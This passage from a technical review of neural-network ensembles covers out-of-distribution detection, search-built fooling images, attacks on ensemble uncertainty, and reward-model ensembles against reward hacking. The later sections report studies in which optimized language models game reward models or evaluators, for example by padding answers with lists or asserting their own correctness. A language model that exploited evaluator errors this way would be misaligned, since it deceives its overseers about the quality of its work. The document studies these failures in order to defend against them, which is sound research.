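| Entropy | 0.860 | 62.1% | 0.882 | 58.0% |
| Energy | 0.886 | 47.7% | 0.902 | 43.4% |
| Members' average entropy | – | – | 0.881 | 57.5% |
| Mutual information | – | – | 0.835 | 78.8% |

Mutual information, the measure of disagreement, did worse than the entropy of a single network. Members can disagree strongly only if each is confident, and on these images each member was often unsure. Mutual information was the best score only on a dataset of images that other researchers had selected because they fooled a similar network into confident predictions.

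Xia and Bouganis suggest that ensembles help because each member makes different mistakes as a detector, and averaging cancels some of them. This would explain why the members' average entropy does about as well as the ensemble's entropy, even though it ignores disagreement between members.

In the table, five networks scored by entropy also did slightly worse than one network scored by energy. Comparing only confidence or entropy would therefore make the ensemble look more necessary than it is. But energy can fail too. The largest logit usually grows without limit along a line away from the data, so energy scores can make an absurd heart rate look extremely familiar.

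### Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of four networks has four times as many weights as one of its members. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares an ensemble of four ResNet-18 image classifiers with a single wider network. The comparison uses the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. The ensemble and the wide network both scored 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same classes.

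At every input, the ensemble's Brier score equals the members' average score minus the variance of their probabilities, summed over the classes. The more the members disagree, the more the ensemble improves on their average score. Suppose there are two classes, and two members give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The ensemble gives the correct class 0.7 and scores 0.18, and the difference of 0.08 is the variance summed over both classes.

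Abe and colleagues then checked whether the wide network improved on the same images as the ensemble. The correlation between the two sets of improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Both values are about as high as they would expect between two equally good ensembles.

They also found that members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, as the usual explanation predicts. But the difference almost vanished when they compared images for which the members' individual uncertainties had the same average. Disagreement therefore added little information about the shift beyond what the members' individual uncertainties already provided.

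These results are strong evidence that a well-chosen larger network can match an ensemble on moderately shifted images. But all the shifted datasets contained the same classes as the training data, so the experiments don't show whether a larger network detects objects from other classes as well as an ensemble does. They also don't cover inputs whose features have been multiplied. As the features are scaled up, a wider ReLU network still becomes certain in almost every direction, while the members of an ensemble might disagree. Abe and colleagues also acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble can be hard.

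### Disagreement shrinks as models grow

One could also build an ensemble of larger networks rather than replace the ensemble with a single larger network. However, Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that larger networks in an ensemble may disagree less than smaller ones.

Mutual information can understate the disagreement between networks when an ensemble's members are themselves ensembles. Suppose each network is certain of either A or B, with equal probability. The mutual information over many such networks is 1 bit. If the networks are grouped into sub-ensembles of 12 and each group's average is treated as one prediction, most averages are close to 0.5, and the mutual information across the groups is only about 0.06 bits. The individual networks still disagree just as much, but averaging within each group removes most of that disagreement from the predictions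 being compared.

Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into larger and larger groups. As the groups grew, their disagreement with each other on images of house numbers fell sharply, and the AUROC based on that disagreement slowly declined. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network behaves like such a group because its layers average over many internal units. In one experiment, Kirsch extracted ten different sub-networks from a single wide network, and they disagreed almost as much as separately trained networks. This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

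Kirsch also writes that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function, whatever their starting weights. When the networks are trained on squared error, this is true only if their initial outputs are zero. Otherwise, each network's output away from the training data still depends partly on its random starting function, so the ensemble members can disagree there.

Ensemble members can disagree less without the ensemble getting worse at detection. Kirsch trained ten-member ensembles of increasing width on handwritten digits. Mutual information fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but the AUROC for detecting images of clothing rose slightly. Kirsch cites an earlier study by Fellaji and Pennerath that found the AUROC fell substantially for similar ensembles on CIFAR-10. In either case, a mutual information threshold that worked for small members could miss most OOD inputs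 with larger ones, so users need to reset it.

### Why confidence works on images at all

A single network's entropy reached an AUROC of 0.860 in the test by Xia and Bouganis, which is surprising if such networks become certain far from their data. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue that this happens because unfamiliar images often land near decision boundaries in the last layer, where confidence is low.

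Let $h$ be the vector of features that the last hidden layer produces and $w_c$ the final layer's weights for class $c$. Leaving out the constants, the logit is

$$z_c = w_c\cdot h = \lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_c,$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the two vectors. Training produces weight vectors of similar length that point in well-separated directions, and the features of each class line up with its own vector. An image of something else tends to have fewer of the patterns that the network looks for, so $\lVert h\rVert$ is smaller. The patterns it does have tend to occur in unusual combinations, so $h$ doesn't line up well with any class.

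For $K$ classes with evenly spread weight vectors of length 1, Pearce and colleagues approximate the confidence as

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\exp\!\left[-\lVert h\rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1}+\max_c\cos\theta_c\right)\right]}.$$

With ten classes, a feature length of 10 and a cosine of 0.9, the confidence is 0.9996. Halving the length reduces the confidence to 0.95. If the cosine also falls to 0.5, it drops to 0.70.

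Scaling up an image or a patient's features instead makes $h$ longer, which raises confidence. This explains how confidence can detect unfamiliar photographs fairly well but corrupted heart rates very poorly. The ordinary hospital networks, including the ensemble members, also had only one hidden layer, which gave them less opportunity to filter out unfamiliar patterns.

Pearce and colleagues tested the filtering idea on 9 × 9 images of digits in which each pixel is black or white. They drew $2^{27}$ random images, about 134 million, and found that those with the highest confidence looked somewhat like digits. This makes it unlikely that nonsense images with high confidence fill much of this input space. But there are $2^{81}$ possible images, so the test can't rule out small regions of high confidence.

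They also estimated why detection falls short of a perfect AUROC. They trained networks on each of five image datasets and used the other four as OOD inputs. Entropy reached an average AUROC of 88.4%. A density model fitted to the last layer's features reached 92.6%, so they attributed the 4.2-point difference to unfamiliar images whose features fall where the classifier is confident, or to familiar images with ambiguous classes. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images produce the same features.

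This attribution depends on how well the density model fits, and the split between the two causes varies widely across datasets, which the averages don't show. For networks trained on images of clothing, overconfidence accounted for a loss of 9.7 points and overlap for 1.5. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, overconfidence accounted for 2.0 points and overlap for 17.5. Extrapolation is therefore more than a minor problem on some datasets. The study used only unrelated datasets as OOD inputs, and its results don't extend to images altered to mislead the network.

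### Does a classifier answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which class an input belongs to, whereas OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently classify an airplane if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

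A classifier's uncertainty about the label doesn't reliably show whether the input is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier should be unsure about the label even though the photographs are familiar. When Li and colleagues used these photographs as the familiar inputs, they got an AUROC of only about 0.6. Images of striped textures, which are unfamiliar, got about the same uncertainty as familiar photographs. Across 14 ImageNet models, scores based on the logits had an average FPR95 of more than 60%.

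These figures are compatible with those of Pearce and colleagues. In the test by Xia and Bouganis, the entropy of a single network had an AUROC of 0.860 and an FPR95 of 62%. This detector is much better than guessing, but it still misses most OOD images at a threshold that a user might well choose.

Both papers also identify feature overlap as a serious cause of failure. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 0.537, because training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs. An ensemble can help only if some members happen to learn features that the others lack.

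Li and colleagues make a separate argument against ensembles. They write that unlimited familiar data would remove the uncertainty about a model's weights, so epistemic uncertainty would disappear even though OOD inputs would still exist. Their example is a Bayesian model of a classifier's last layer, which got worse at detecting OOD inputs as the training data grew.

That experiment doesn't show whether the members of an ensemble will disagree beyond the data, because all versions of the classifier shared the same features. Enough data can fully determine a linear last layer, but not every weight of a whole network. In the one-input example with training points at −1 and 1, repeating the points never constrains a unit that is off at both. Separately trained networks can therefore still disagree beyond the data, though they aren't guaranteed to.

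The broader argument is harder to answer. As Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out, the best possible OOD score is the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}.$$

The density ratio measures how much more common an input is in the new distribution than in the familiar one, and it doesn't depend on the prediction task. For the hospital, whether a patient is likely to die would be irrelevant. A classifier's uncertainty can approximate the ratio only to the extent that unusual patients are also hard to classify. A density model of the familiar data doesn't provide the ratio either, because it doesn't model the new distribution. Li and colleagues give examples of better density models that are worse at detection.

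### Where ensembles stand in 2026

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, November 2026) benchmarks many uncertainty methods on ImageNet, with three runs per method. An ordinary ensemble clearly outperformed a single network at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals from another collection, but the single network was highly competitive at deciding which familiar images to leave to a human. An ensemble's extra computation is therefore easier to justify for detecting images unlike the training data than for catching mistakes on familiar ones.

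More members bring small additional gains. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), going from five to ten members raised an ensemble-based method's detection scores on five OOD datasets by 0.007 to 0.010. A method that needs only one network scored 0.885 on images of house numbers, compared with 0.943 for the five-member version.

However, some single networks do better than ensembles. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) introduces a network that combines the outputs of several internal experts in one pass. Trained on CIFAR-10, it scored 91.6 on images of house numbers, while an ensemble of five ordinary networks scored 84.8. On CIFAR-100, whose images are much closer to the training data, they scored 89.3 and 89.2. This comparison comes from the paper that proposes the method, so other researchers should repeat it.

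Changing the detection score can also improve detection more than adding networks does. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares scores on one network trained on CIFAR-100. Plain confidence had an average AUROC of 0.756, while ViM, which combines logits with features, reached 0.910. This 15-point gain is far larger than the two or three points that ensembling added in the tests by Xia and Bouganis and by Zamyatin and colleagues. But Li and colleagues found that ViM did not consistently beat simpler scores on ImageNet, so users have to test it on their own task.

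### A protocol for testing an ensemble

The first data shifts to test are those that could plausibly occur when the ensemble is in use. Their results are best kept separate, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.

- **Corrupted values.** Multiply one feature at a time by 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, in its original units. Then try typical errors such as swapped columns. For images, use blur, noise and other distortions of increasing strength.
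- **Missing groups.** Remove a group or class from the training data, retrain, and use it as the OOD set. Include groups that resemble the rest, since very different ones make the task too easy.
- **Another source.** Test on data from a different hospital, camera or year.

For each shift, you can train a separate classifier on the raw inputs, using both familiar and out-of-distribution examples, and test it on held-out ones. Li and colleagues use this kind of classifier to estimate the best possible result from a network's features. If the classifier can separate the two groups and the ensemble can't, the ensemble is missing information that the inputs contain. When both fail, the result is only weak evidence of a problem with the ensemble.

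The results should include the AUROC and the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that will be used in practice. That threshold should be chosen using only data like the training data. If none of 300 OOD inputs is accepted, the true share could still be about 1%, so a small test set can't show that it is close to zero. The results should also include the accuracy on the accepted OOD inputs, because a missed shift matters most when the predictions are wrong.

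It helps to list predictive entropy, the members' average entropy and mutual information side by side. If the first two are similar and mutual information is low, most of the predictive entropy comes from the members' own uncertainty. The best choice of score also depends on the decision. Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods and found that some ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. A score that is good at finding OOD inputs may therefore be bad at identifying which predictions more training data would improve.

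The baseline should be the best single-network detector that the same budget allows. The candidates should include one ensemble member with a tuned temperature, tested with entropy, energy and at least one score based on features. They should also include a larger network with about as many weights as the whole ensemble and similar accuracy on familiar data. For tabular data, the comparison should also include a range check and a simple density model. All of these should be tuned on different shifts from those in the final test.

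The training should be repeated at least five times with new random seeds. In the house-number test by Zamyatin and colleagues, the 95% interval for a single network's AUROC ran from 0.869 to 0.917, so one run could have hidden or doubled the ensemble's advantage. If the ensemble beats its own members but not the larger network, its benefit probably comes from extra capacity, and the choice between them depends mainly on the computing resources each needs. These tests don't cover inputs found by optimization, which require a deliberate search.

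## Search for inputs on which all the members are wrongly confident

A test on sampled inputs can miss areas far from the training data where an ensemble is confident. Suppose one image in a billion is meaningless but gets a confidence above 0.95. A random sample of 10,000 images then has about a one in 100,000 chance of including such an image. An optimizer searches for these images directly, and finding one is enough to show that the ensemble has such areas.

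### What a search can do that a sample can't

For example, a linear classifier might have two classes, 784 input pixels, and weights that are all either 0.1 or −0.1. Suppose its logit difference is 0 on a gray image. If every pixel then changes by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel. The logit difference typically moves by 0.1 × 0.1 × √784, or 0.28, which gives a confidence of 0.57. If an optimizer instead moves each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that favors class A, the effects add up to 0.1 × 0.1 × 784, or 7.84, and the confidence is 0.9996.

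Averaging makes the search harder because the average of five members reaches 0.95 only if each member gives the class a probability of at least 0.75. The optimizer therefore has to find an input that all five misclassify.

Such inputs can exist even if the members have nothing in common. Suppose the signs of five members' weights are independent, and the optimizer moves each pixel in the direction that raises the logit difference for most members. Each member's logit difference then rises by about 2.94, and the ensemble's confidence reaches 0.95. With 20 unrelated members, a change of the same size gives a logit difference of about 1.38 and a confidence of 0.80. Networks trained on the same data usually have much in common, which makes such inputs easier to find.

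*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* shows that searching can find inputs that make image classifiers wrongly confident when random sampling doesn't. Existing detectors gave low confidence to images of random noise. The researchers then searched a region around each noise image for the input with the highest confidence. For every method except their own, on at least one dataset, they found an image that received higher confidence than the median real image.

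### Images evolved to fool a network

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave the first large demonstration in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. (A different Nguyen proved the result on connected regions.) They used an evolutionary algorithm that stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step, it picks a stored image, alters it at random and runs the network on the result. The new image replaces the stored one for any class in which it scores higher. This search requires access to the network's output probabilities but not its weights.

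They tried two kinds of image. In the first, every pixel could change independently, which produced something like television static. In the second, a small evolving network computed each pixel's color from its position, which produced patterns with symmetry and repetition.

For a classifier of handwritten digits, both kinds worked almost immediately. Within 50 generations, every run with static had produced, for each of the ten digits, images that people couldn't recognize but that the network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. In the earlier test on 134 million random 9 × 9 images, by contrast, the images classified most confidently looked somewhat like digits. The image sizes differ, but the contrast suggests that even a large random sample may be a poor guide to what a search can find.

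On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, patterned images reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Static reached only 21.59% after 20,000, although it still got at least 99% in 45 classes. The median for static is low more because the search was hard than because the network was safe. When Nguyen and colleagues used the network's gradients to change the pixels directly, they also got mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence.

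For comparison, the median confidence on real photographs that the network classified correctly was 86.7%. A threshold high enough to reject half of the patterned images would therefore also reject more than half of those photographs.

### Do the images show that confident regions are large?

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the results to the size of the decision regions. A discriminative classifier may assign a class a much larger region than its training examples occupy, and it can be highly confident about an image deep inside that region even if the image looks nothing like the examples. Kardan and Stanley (2016), in *Fitted Learning*, similarly argue that ordinary networks learn good borders between classes but don't confine each class to the area around its data.

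Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà later made a similar argument about open regions. But a search finds individual points without measuring how large the confident regions are, so the images would also exist if those regions were tiny and scattered.

Many of the patterned images also contained features typical of their class, such as the red stitching on a white background in the "baseball" image. Nguyen and colleagues note that evolution only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not every feature of the object. The high confidence may therefore be due to features shared with real images of the class, as well as to distance from the training data.

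### Retraining on the fooling images

An obvious response is to add the fooling images to the training data as an extra class. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on the digit classifier, evolved new images against the retrained network, added those too, and repeated this until they had 15 networks. By then, about a quarter of the training images were fooling images. The median confidence on newly evolved images dropped to 73% for the fourth network and 76% for the seventh, but it rose again each time and was 99.15% for the last.

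Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. After one round with 9,000 fooling images, the median confidence on new ones fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the network seems to have learned to recognize the image generator's style. It put 45 of 70 patterned images from another source in the extra class, even though people had bred those images to look like recognizable objects. The low median is good evidence that retraining protects against this generator, but another kind of search could produce images in a different style.

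### Images that fool several networks

If each network were fooled by different images, averaging their predictions would be a strong defense. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether this was the case by evolving patterned images to fool one network and showing them to another. The two networks had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights, like two members of an ordinary ensemble.

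| Training data | Both networks chose the same class | Both did so with at least 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 64.4% | 6.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 46.0% | 27.3% |

Agreement on ImageNet is striking because it has 1,000 classes. But two networks were both nearly certain much less often than they agreed, so averaging them would have lowered the confidence on most of these images. Networks with different architectures agreed less often. AlexNet chose the same class as GoogLeNet for 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet chose the same class as AlexNet for 17.3% of the images evolved against AlexNet.

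These rates understate the risk to an ensemble, because the search had targeted only one network. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also ran it against the average of three networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet (a slight variation on AlexNet). After 4,000 generations, they had images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. On these images, each network must have given the class at least 70%.

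The median over all classes was 65.2%, lower than the 88.11% for a single network, although the single-network search ran for 5,000 generations. A score of 65.2% doesn't require all three networks to agree, since two could be certain while the third rejects the class. So averaging probably reduced the number of classes with highly confident fooling images, but it left hundreds of them.

### Attacks on whole ensembles

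Later attacks used gradients instead of evolution. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks (2016)* altered photographs to mislead four networks at once. The images also misled a fifth network almost every time, if any wrong class counted as a success. Forcing a particular wrong class was harder, and some images failed to do this even on the four networks used to create them.

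*Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness (2020)* points out that the inputs that fool both members of a two-model ensemble are a subset of those that fool either one. It also reports that shrinking this overlap isn't enough to make an ensemble robust. One reason is that one very confident member can decide the average. If one member gives a wrong class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.3, the average is 0.645, so the ensemble still chooses that class.

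Both of those attacks start from familiar images. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, started from unfamiliar ones, such as house numbers shown to a model trained on CIFAR-10. At each step, their attack changes the pixels slightly to raise the probability of whichever class the model currently ranks highest. This is easier than forcing a chosen class, because the class being raised already ranks first. They tested ordinary ensembles and three methods that replace or extend the usual output layer, and concluded that such methods can fail badly even when the changes are too small for a person to notice.

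In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), ordinary ensembles were the least robust of the methods tested when the attack targeted the uncertainty itself, and MC dropout tended to be the most robust. The researchers call these results preliminary. The ranking may partly depend on the attack, because dropout's randomness makes the gradients noisy and a stronger attack would average them over many runs.

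These results matter most where somebody benefits from fooling the model, or where an optimizer is already part of the system. They matter less for accidental errors, such as a typing error that multiplies a heart rate by ten, because the person who makes the error isn't searching for an input that fools the model.

### Reward models under optimization

Language-model training often includes such an optimizer. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with each pair labeled to show which answer a person preferred. Usually, the softmax function converts the two scores into predicted probabilities that a person prefers each answer.

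One way to use the scores is best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Another is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. This usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the original.

Both methods favor answers that the reward model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)* explains that a reward model can be accurate on average over the preference data and still fail, because optimization concentrates on answers where the model's error is large and positive. This failure is called reward hacking or overoptimization.

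Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were the first to test ensembles as a defense in this setting. They used a reward model with 7 billion weights as the "gold" standard in place of human judges, and trained much smaller ones on its preferences. The five members of each ensemble had the same pretraining and preference data, and differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues combined the members' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

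Using ensembles to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model. With a quarter of the preference labels flipped to imitate human disagreement, the improvement was about 75%. In that noisy setting, however, using the mean of the members' scores still led to overoptimization, while using the minimum or penalizing variance did not.

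Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. With a small KL penalty of 0.01, both methods prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the gold score.

### Does different pretraining help?

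Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more negative conclusion using human labels. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

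The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out preference data, but their scores differed more on outputs that had been optimized against one of them. In one test, a reward model with 3 billion weights chose the best of 64 summaries. This raised the average score by 2.21 points when measured by the same model, by 1.96 when measured by models with the same pretraining, and by 1.68 when measured by models with different pretraining. So models with the same pretraining have part of the overestimate in common.

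The table compares the two kinds of ensemble using the mean score. The win rates are for the 3-billion-weight models and are the share of prompts on which the chosen answer beat one from the original language model. The last two columns show the quality of summaries after reinforcement learning with 220-million-weight reward models. A larger reward model judged all the results.

| Reward model | Win rate, best of 64 summaries | Win rate, best of 32 chat replies | Quality after RL, KL penalty 0.03 | Quality after RL, KL penalty 0.01 |
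|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% | 77.9% | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Five, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Five, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% | −0.34 | −0.82 |

Pretraining the members differently helped in every column. But relaxing the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 made the summaries worse even with the more diverse ensemble, so the optimizer was still exploiting errors. The larger reward model may have missed some of these errors because it was trained on the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they used a separate language model as the judge.

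Eisenstein and colleagues also identified habits that all the members rewarded. About 8% of the chat replies in the preference data contained a list, but after training against the ensemble, about half did. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, however, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. They suggest that optimization moves the answers to areas where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà describe the same failure for classifiers, though here the evidence comes from observed behavior rather than from the shape of any region.

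Pretraining several large models takes a lot of compute, so much of the later work was on ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation (2024)* attached three output layers to one shared network and got results similar to those of three full reward models. *UMM-RM (2025)* cites a comparison in which members with their own small adjustments to the shared network resisted reward hacking better than members with only their own output layers. Both designs start from a single pretrained model, so their members lack the kind of diversity that helped most in the table.

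### Why more members don't remove a shared error

Work from 2026 makes the limit precise. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider $J$ judges whose errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. The error of their mean score has the variance

$$v=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

As $J$ grows, $v$ approaches $\rho\sigma^2$, not zero. If the errors have roughly normal tails, the highest-scoring of $K$ answers is overrated on average by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, apart from any error that is constant for the prompt. With one judge and 32 answers, this bound is $2.63\sigma$. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 lower it to $2.04\sigma$, but with 1,000 answers it rises to $2.88\sigma$. A longer search can therefore cancel the entire benefit of the additional judges.

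Disagreement among judges can't reveal the error they share. If every judge overrates an answer by 3 points, their scores are the same as if the answer were 3 points better and they had all judged it correctly. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation based only on the judges' scores can distinguish these two cases without further assumptions.

In one of their tests, four judges reduced the error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose mistakes look like errors shared by the other four. In a test with known answers to math problems, five judges chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the mean at choosing correct answers.

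*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives a similar limit for training with a KL penalty. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If all the members score an answer 1 too high, their mean does too. With $\lambda=0.1$, this error multiplies the answer's odds against a correctly scored one by about 22,000. As the number of members $n$ grows, the result approaches the one that their long-run average score would produce, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. That result is ideal only if the long-run average is correct.

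Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, give an example of this in training. They trained a language model on school math problems without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed although the reward kept rising, and the solutions contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

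They then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators from different model families, one of which was the model in training. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. This is strong evidence that the evaluators shared weaknesses, because a single low probability sharply lowers an average of log-probabilities. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. Giving a single evaluator outside information, by including the correct answer in just 1% of the evaluation prompts, largely prevented the collapse.

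### How rewards differ from class probabilities

These results don't transfer directly to classifiers, because a reward is an unbounded score. In an ensemble of five classifiers, one member can change the average probability of a class by at most 0.2. A reward model that overrates an answer by 10 points raises the mean of five by 2 points, even if the other four are right. Optimization against a mean reward can therefore succeed by exploiting errors in a single member. This makes the minimum more attractive for rewards than for class probabilities, since it is too high only when every member's score is too high.

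Far from the data, disagreement among reward models also behaves differently from disagreement among classifiers. Suppose three reward models score an input at distance $\alpha$ as $\alpha$, $2\alpha$ and $3\alpha$. Three classifiers with these logit differences would all become certain of the same class, with no mutual information, but the variance of the rewards is $2\alpha^2/3$ and keeps growing. With half the variance as a penalty, the combined reward is $2\alpha-\alpha^2/3$, which peaks at $\alpha=3$ and then falls. Subtracting the standard deviation instead leaves about $1.18\alpha$, which keeps rising. A variance penalty can therefore stop an optimizer where a classifier ensemble would show no disagreement, but only if the members' slopes differ. Text answers also can't move along a line indefinitely, so this is only a tendency.

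Rewards also have no natural zero. Adding 5 points to every answer for a given prompt doesn't change which answer a reward model scores higher, so the preference data can't determine this constant. If the members have different constants, the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the scores of each pair towards zero.

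Finally, an unfamiliar answer may be what the developer wants. A classifier should usually be unsure about an input unlike its training data, but a language model can improve only by giving answers that it rarely gave before. Penalizing every departure from the preference data would prevent reward hacking, but also much of the improvement.

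## Train the members to disagree away from the data

An ensemble fails to flag an unfamiliar input when its members make the same confident mistake. The usual method relies on random starting weights to prevent this. Several other methods explicitly train the members to disagree, and they differ mainly in where they create the disagreement and what extra data they need.

### Why random starts aren't enough

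The members of an ordinary ensemble have the same training data, architecture and training objective. In *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) attribute any differences between them to the random starting weights, the random order of the examples, and the number of different solutions that training can reach. Nothing prevents two members from learning the same function. Larger networks may also have fewer separate solutions where training can get stuck, because the loss at such a solution has to curve upwards in every direction, and more weights mean more directions.

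In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) study simplified networks in which the hidden layer keeps its random weights and training adjusts only the last layer. They prove that if each member has more hidden units than there are training examples, the average of infinitely many members makes the same prediction as one infinitely wide network at every input, including inputs far from the data. Abe and colleagues had found a similar match between ensembles and wide networks in real image classifiers.

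In this model, disagreement also shrinks with width. When the hidden units' outputs follow a normal distribution, the variance of the members' predictions at an input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(x)=\frac{C\,u(x)}{D-N-1},$$

where $D$ is the number of hidden units, $N$ is the number of training examples, $u(x)$ is the uncertainty of an ideal Bayesian model and $C$ doesn't depend on $x$. With six examples, going from 200 units to 2,000 makes the variance about ten times smaller, although the members know no more than before. With other distributions, the variance may not even be proportional to $u(x)$. In an experiment with ReLU units, Dern and colleagues found that the two differed substantially.

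Members of real ensembles may disagree more than this, because their outputs don't start at zero. But classic methods of forcing more diversity, such as resampling the training data, harmed ensembles of large networks in several studies that Dern and colleagues cite.

### Anchored ensembles

The usual penalty on large weights pulls every member towards zero and so makes the members more alike. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, instead pull each member towards its own random set of weights, called its anchor. Member $j$ minimizes

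$$-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_j(y_n\mid x_n)+\frac1N\sum_i\frac{(\theta_{j,i}-a_{j,i})^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

The first term is the usual training objective. In the second, $\theta_{j,i}$ is the member's $i$-th weight and $a_{j,i}$ is its anchor, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_i$.

A weight that doesn't affect the training loss moves to its anchor. One example is the coefficient of the unit $r(x-1.5)$ in the one-input network above. The usual penalty would shrink it to zero in every member, so all of them would predict A far to the right. With anchors, it varies between members. With a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier example, all the members agree there in 89% of five-member ensembles, compared with 16% when the standard deviation is 8. But a larger $\sigma_i$ also weakens the penalty, so the network may fit the training data less sensibly.

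The table gives the share of inputs on which networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, had a confidence of at least 90%. The "edge" images are the unfamiliar ones closest to the training data. (In a parallel test on CIFAR-10, they were two classes held out of training.)

| Model | Test accuracy | Training images | Edge images | Photographs | Digits | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
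| One network, usual penalty | 86.8% | 66.0% | 58.4% | 14.3% | 16.0% | 36.4% |
| Five, no penalty | 89.0% | 73.3% | 58.1% | 30.1% | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| Five, usual penalty | 87.8% | 63.4% | 42.9% | 11.5% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Five, anchored | 88.0% | 63.1% | 45.2% | 6.5% | 4.1% | 0.6% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, since those ensembles were about equally confident on the training images. Anchoring almost eliminated confident predictions on noise but didn't help on the edge images. It needed no extra data, and the anchored ensemble was one percentage point less accurate than the ensemble without a penalty. The hospital records showed the same contrast between extreme and mildly unfamiliar inputs.

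### Repulsive ensembles

D'Angelo and Fortuin train all the members together and push them apart at every step. They measure the similarity of two members' weights with a kernel, a function that is 1 for identical weights and falls towards 0 as the weights move apart:

$$k(w_i,w_j)=e^{-\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2/h}.$$

Each training step then moves member $i$ in the direction

$$\nabla_{w_i}\log p(w_i\mid \text{data})-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}.$$

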